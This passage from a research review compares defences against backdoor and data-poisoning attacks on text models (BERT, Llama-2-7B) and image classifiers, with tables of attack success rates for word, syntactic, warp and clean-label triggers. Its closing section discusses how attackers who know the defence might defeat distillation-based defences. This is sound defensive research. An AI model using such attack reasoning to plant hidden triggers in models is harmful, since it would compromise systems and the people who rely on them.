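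Liu and colleagues measured this baseline with a BERT model trained on unpoisoned data, which they tested on the same triggered texts as their defence, DPoE. The DPoE results in the table are for the version with R-Drop, a denoising technique that trains a model to give the same prediction when different random neurons are switched off. The mixed attack puts one of the three triggers in each poisoned text.

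| Dataset and trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR, undefended | ASR, DPoE | ASR, unpoisoned model | Clean accuracy, DPoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, word | 5% | 97.81% | 6.14% | 11.18% | 91.2% |
| SST-2, sentence | 5% | 99.78% | 12.61% | 21.93% | 91.5% |
| SST-2, syntactic | 20% | 95.83% | 23.03% | 25.22% | 88.9% |
| SST-2, mixed | 20% | 96.84% | 12.65% | 20.61% | 89.7% |
| Offensive tweets, word | 5% | 99.84% | 7.59% | 7.11% | 84.9% |
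| Offensive tweets, sentence | 5% | 100% | 6.14% | 6.14% | 84.2% |
| Offensive tweets, syntactic | 20% | 98.55% | 5.01% | 5.33% | 85.0% |
| Offensive tweets, mixed | 20% | 98.86% | 5.88% | 4.90% | 83.7% |
| AG News, word | 5% | 99.95% | 0.91% | 0.70% | 94.9% |
| AG News, sentence | 5% | 100% | 0.82% | 0.67% | 92.5% |
| AG News, syntactic | 20% | 99.84% | 11.30% | 5.23% | 92.5% |
| AG News, mixed | 20% | 99.89% | 10.07% | 2.05% | 90.8% |

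DPoE shows no sign of a remaining backdoor with syntactic triggers on SST-2. Its score of 23.03% is almost four times the 6.14% with word triggers, but the unpoisoned model scores 25.22% on the same syntactic texts. The 11.30% on AG News is lower but a worse result, because it is more than twice the unpoisoned model's 5.23%.

On SST-2, DPoE's ASR is below the baseline for every trigger. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that DPoE also resists the changes in meaning that triggers cause. The model may instead have learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target label. Their results with Llama-2-7B, a much larger language model, suggest this. On the offensive tweets, its ASR was zero for sentence and syntactic triggers, although it misclassified almost 20% of clean tweets. A model unaffected by the trigger would normally make some of those mistakes on triggered tweets too, unless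 all its errors were away from the target label.

The same doubt applies to BeDKD, which kept the ASR below 2% for all six attacks on SST-2, far below any of the SST-2 baselines in the table. BeDKD trains its student to move away from the backdoored model's answers on suspected poison, which could teach the student to avoid the target label whenever the trigger appears. But BeDKD and DPoE were tested on different texts, so the baselines may not apply to BeDKD. W2SDefense ended with an ASR of 9% to 11% on SST-2 with a sentence trigger. Without a clean model's score on the same texts, it is hard to tell whether any of the backdoor is left.

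### Words, sentences and syntax

A rare word is probably the worst text trigger for a small teacher, because even a model that only counts words can learn that "cf" means "positive", while understanding a sarcastic review takes a much more capable model. A fixed sentence is about as easy to learn as a rare word, since the model can use any word in it as the cue. A syntactic trigger should be harder because no single word defines it. But the template puts a subordinate clause first, so a small model could often detect it by checking whether the text starts with "when" or "if".

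DPoE's weak model learned the syntactic trigger. With 20% of the offensive tweets poisoned, it gave the poisoned samples' labels high confidence, while the main model gave them low confidence. This counts against the hope that a small text teacher would miss syntactic triggers, although pretraining may have helped the weak model by teaching it some grammar.

The choice of denoising technique mattered most for syntactic triggers. Reweighting helped on SST-2 but not on AG News. Label smoothing did far better than reweighting on AG News, with an ASR of 0.05%, but slightly worse on SST-2, with an ASR of 17.98%, so neither is a safe default.

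Defences that look for odd words fail more predictably. Liu and colleagues also tested ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence less natural. On SST-2, it reduced the ASR to 18.75% for word triggers, but only to 92.76% for sentence triggers and 93.31% for syntactic triggers. A defence tested only on rare-word triggers can therefore look much more effective than it is.

### Patches and whole-image patterns

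Four of the image defences report results on CIFAR-10. All their dirty-label attacks poison 10% of the training set.

| Method | Network | Trusted data | Average clean accuracy, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap and Replace | WideResNet-16-1 | 5% of the training set | 88.5% |
| HARVEY | WideResNet-16-1 | None | 89.6% |
| Trapping and Removing | WideResNet-16-1 | None | 89.8% |
| NT-ML | ResNet-18 | 5% of the training set | 91.1% |

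The next table covers triggers that look the same, or nearly the same, in every image. The faint noise and the smooth pattern are both hard to see, and the smooth pattern also avoids the sharp artefacts that reveal many triggers. The colour-reduction attack, BPP, slightly reduces the number of colours in the image.

| Trigger | Method | ASR, undefended | ASR, defended | Clean accuracy, defended |
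|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patch | Trap and Replace | 99.98% | 1.21% | 84.4% |
| White square | Trap and Replace | 96.91% | 3.14% | 84.0% |
| BadNets patch | HARVEY | 100% | 1.50% | 89.5% |
| BadNets patch | Trapping and Removing | 99.93% | 0.00% | 89.8% |
| BadNets patch | NT-ML | 97.89% | 1.84% | 89.1% |
| Blended image | Trap and Replace | 99.11% | 10.59% | 83.8% |
| Blended image | HARVEY | 98.78% | 0.99% | 89.4% |
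| Blended image | Trapping and Removing | 98.63% | 0.01% | 89.1% |
| Watermark | Trap and Replace | 99.61% | 12.66% | 80.0% |
| Smooth pattern | Trap and Replace | 98.14% | 4.23% | 83.6% |
| Faint noise | Trap and Replace | 100% | 0.74% | 84.0% |
| Colour reduction | NT-ML | 99.22% | 2.57% | 89.2% |

Every method handles the patch well, but this gives little reason to expect that LfD would. Trap and Replace, HARVEY and the decoy in Trapping and Removing all rely on some part of the system learning the trigger easily. A small teacher trained on the same images would probably learn the patch easily too.

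A trigger image blended faintly across the whole picture should be almost as bad for a small teacher. The blended image is the same each time, so even a linear classifier can detect it by adding up weak evidence from many pixels.

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the blended image and the watermark had the highest ASRs after the defence. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the blended image again had the highest ASR of four attacks, at 11.33%. Some of these successes may be ordinary classification errors. A clean network with 84% accuracy and evenly spread errors would have an ASR of about 1.8% on normal CIFAR-10 images, and it would probably make more mistakes on images with another picture mixed in. The paper reports no result for an unpoisoned network on the blended images, so the share of ordinary errors is unknown.

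Patterns that cover the image can also hide the object, which is a second problem for a teacher. Huo and Wolter report that their defended network gave the true class to 87.7% of images with the patch, but 67.4% with colour reduction and only 43.7% with Refool, a clean-label attack that adds a reflection like one seen in glass. Refool's ASR was 3.62%, so the network rarely chose the target label but still misclassified most of the images. A teacher like this would keep the student away from the target label but could not reliably give it the true one.

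### Warps and triggers that vary

A small teacher is most likely to miss WaNet's warp and triggers that vary with the image. A simple filter can't detect the warp, and the training data includes correctly labelled images with other warps, so a network can't just learn to give every distorted picture the target label. Triggers that vary with the image are similarly hard to learn because the network has to find what the different versions have in common.

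The attack that Zhao and Wressnegger call IAB is the one that appeared earlier as Dynamic.

| Trigger | Method | ASR, undefended | ASR, defended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | HARVEY | 98.55% | 0.30% | 87.2% |
| WaNet | Trapping and Removing | 92.27% | 1.33% | 88.9% |
| WaNet | NT-ML | 92.34% | 0.89% | 89.2% |
| Dynamic | HARVEY | 99.80% | 1.66% | 88.7% |
| Dynamic | Trapping and Removing | 85.03% | 1.06% | 90.0% |

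These final ASRs are as low as those for the patch, but they were harder to achieve. Zhu and colleagues removed the decoy method's four additional losses one at a time. Each removal raised the ASRs for WaNet and Dynamic to between 65% and 92%, while the ASR for the blended image stayed at 0% in three of the four cases. They explain that a small decoy takes several epochs to learn a complex trigger reliably, and the main network can use its greater capacity to learn the trigger in the meantime.

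LfD's small teacher may well fail to learn the warp, but its large student can learn it from the false labels. The defence then depends on giving the teacher enough weight in the student's training.

Zhao and Wressnegger ran the same attacks on two networks, so HARVEY's results allow an unusual comparison by network size. Precision here is the share of discarded images that were poisoned.

| Trigger | Precision, WideResNet-16-1 | Precision, ResNet-18 |
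|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 83.0% | 55.7% |
| Trojan pattern | 76.0% | 74.6% |
| Blended image | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| Label-consistent attack | 69.3% | 60.7% |
| Dynamic (IAB) | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| WaNet | 49.9% | 67.4% |

The smaller network picked out simple triggers more precisely than the larger one, but complex triggers less precisely. It discarded about 5,000 clean images along with the 5,000 poisoned ones when the trigger was WaNet, but only about 1,000 clean images when it was the patch. This fits the idea that small networks specialise easily in simple triggers and have trouble with complex ones.

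This is still weak support for LfD, because the two networks differ in design as well as size, and the smaller one nevertheless caught 99.5% of the WaNet samples.

Wang and colleagues also tested a feature-space attack, the Latent Backdoor Attack, which plants the backdoor in the network's hidden layers. When the attack targeted the layers before the twelfth, replacing only the classification head left an ASR of 90.62%. Adding the image-reconstruction task reduced it to 4.56%. A small teacher might escape such an attack if the attacker optimised the trigger for a larger network's features, but none of these papers tests that.

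### Clean-label attacks

In a clean-label attack, the patched pictures labelled "cat" really are cats, so a correct teacher agrees with the label. The blended target is therefore "cat" whatever weight the teacher gets, and a weighting rule based on disagreement between teacher and label detects none. The student can still learn that the square means "cat", and will then classify a dog with a square as a cat.

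However, the teacher's confidence may matter. The label-consistent attack alters the cats to make them hard to recognise. For example, the student, judging by the animal alone, might give an altered cat a probability of 0.4 for "cat", while the teacher has a weight of 0.7.

- If the teacher gives "cat" 0.95, the target is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.95 = 0.965$. The animal explains only 0.4 of this, so the student has a strong incentive to use the square for the rest.
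- If the teacher finds the altered cat as hard as the student does and gives it 0.4, the target is 0.58 and the incentive is much weaker. If the student followed only the teacher, it would disappear.

A teacher whose predictions for the altered cats are uncertain therefore protects the student better than one that confidently predicts the right answer. A small network's predictions might well be uncertain for these images, unless it has learned the square. This is an inference from the loss function, and nobody has tested it on LfD.

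NT-ML offers some indirect support. Its second network trains on the first one's predictions with the labelled class removed, so "truck" is never the target for a truck with the trigger. Although this removes a correct label in the label-consistent attack, it reduced that attack's ASR from 99.97% to 45.89% before any trusted data was used. The reductions were smaller for the other two clean-label attacks, at 12 and 15 points, and for the dirty-label patch, where ASR fell only from 97.89% to 91.17%. Huo and Wolter found that the first network used only the trigger to classify a triggered truck, while the second relied more on the body of the truck.

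The table gives the final results on CIFAR-10. SIG overlays a wave pattern, and Narcissus optimises a faint trigger using public images from outside the training set.

| Attack | Method | Poisoning rate | ASR, undefended | ASR, defended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | Trap and Replace | 10% | 99.93% | 0.02% | 83.0% |
| SIG | Trapping and Removing | 10% | 70.50% | 0.00% | 89.4% |
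| Label-consistent | Trap and Replace | 10% | 90.42% | 5.41% | 82.6% |
| Label-consistent | HARVEY | 5% | 99.87% | 0.83% | 89.9% |
| Label-consistent | NT-ML | 8% | 99.97% | 1.92% | 88.8% |
| Refool | NT-ML | 8% | 90.69% | 3.62% | 82.7% |
| Narcissus | NT-ML | 8% | 86.48% | 8.96% | 89.2% |

Clean-label attacks can't poison more images than the target class contains. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 10% uses the whole class. On CIFAR-100, where each class makes up 1% of the data, Refool's ASR stayed below 20% even with every image of the target class poisoned. A low ASR on a dataset with many classes may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a good defence.

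These attacks also seem to be less deeply embedded in the network. When Wang and colleagues replaced the classification head without using the reconstruction task, the ASR fell to 27% for SIG and 46% for the label-consistent attack, but stayed at 99.99% for the faint noise. Zhu and colleagues describe SIG's backdoor as more delicate because the trigger competes with the real features of the target class. This can both help and hinder their method. Without the loss that preserves what the decoy has already learned, the decoy failed to retain SIG's backdoor and the ASR rose to 81%, while the ASR for the patch stayed at 0%.

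### Several triggers and several targets

An attacker can use several triggers with the same target label, or give each trigger its own target. Research presented at AAAI 2026 found that current defences do not work well enough against attacks with several targets or mixed triggers.

DPoE's results on mixed triggers are more encouraging, but all three of its triggers share one target label. If the test texts were split evenly among the trigger types, averaging DPoE's results for each trigger alone would give an expected mixed ASR of 13.9% on SST-2 and 6.2% on the offensive tweets. The actual figures were slightly lower. On AG News, the actual figure was 10.07%, compared with an expected 4.3%, so mixing the triggers may have made them harder to remove there.

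The image results above all use a single target class, so they don't show how well these methods work against several. In theory, LfD's teacher should be less likely to learn the backdoors when there are more targets. In Manoj and Blum's framework, each extra backdoor takes extra capacity, and the attacker also has to divide the poisoned images among the triggers. If 5,000 poisoned images carry ten triggers with ten targets, each trigger appears in only 500 images, or 1% of the training set. Learning one trigger would then help the network fit at most 1% of the training labels, and a small network could often gain more by learning another real feature.

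The large student has enough capacity to learn all ten triggers and is still trained on 5,000 false labels. A weak model meant to absorb the triggers has the opposite problem from the teacher, because it may learn only the easy ones, leaving the main network to learn the rest.

### Attackers who know the defence

No published work appears to have tested LfD against an attacker who knows it is in use, and the LfD abstract mentions no such test. Huo and Wolter leave this question to future work for NT-ML. They write that few distillation-based defences have succeeded so far and propose studying how an attacker who expects distillation could break one.

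The closest test of a distillation defence is the attack by Ma and colleagues, whose altered images fool even a clean teacher. An attacker who can't see the teacher's responses could try to predict them by training a similar small network, but it is an open question how well the altered images would fool the defender's own teacher.

Researchers have tested the trap and decoy methods more directly. Wang and colleagues tested Trap and Replace against the Latent Backdoor Attack because that attack puts the backdoor in the layers the method keeps. Besides the slow-to-learn triggers described earlier, Zhu and colleagues tested triggers optimised to be hard for a simple branch to learn. Their attacker knew the network's architecture and had the full clean dataset, but could not interfere with training.

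The attack worked as intended in the model used to design these triggers, with an ASR of 99.84% in the main branch and only 55.59% in the simple one. When the researchers trained a new network with the full defence, the ASR fell to 0.01% and clean accuracy was 94.16%. The decoy still absorbed the poisoned samples first, so these triggers, like the slow-to-learn ones, seem to have transferred poorly to a new network. This is good evidence that the defence works against triggers designed around one network, but a trigger designed to work across many networks could be harder to stop.

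An attacker might not need to optimise the trigger to defeat LfD. If small networks learn simple, frequent triggers first, an ordinary white square on enough images would corrupt the teacher. The same square is the easiest trigger for a decoy to absorb, so an attacker would want to know whether the defence uses LfD or a decoy.
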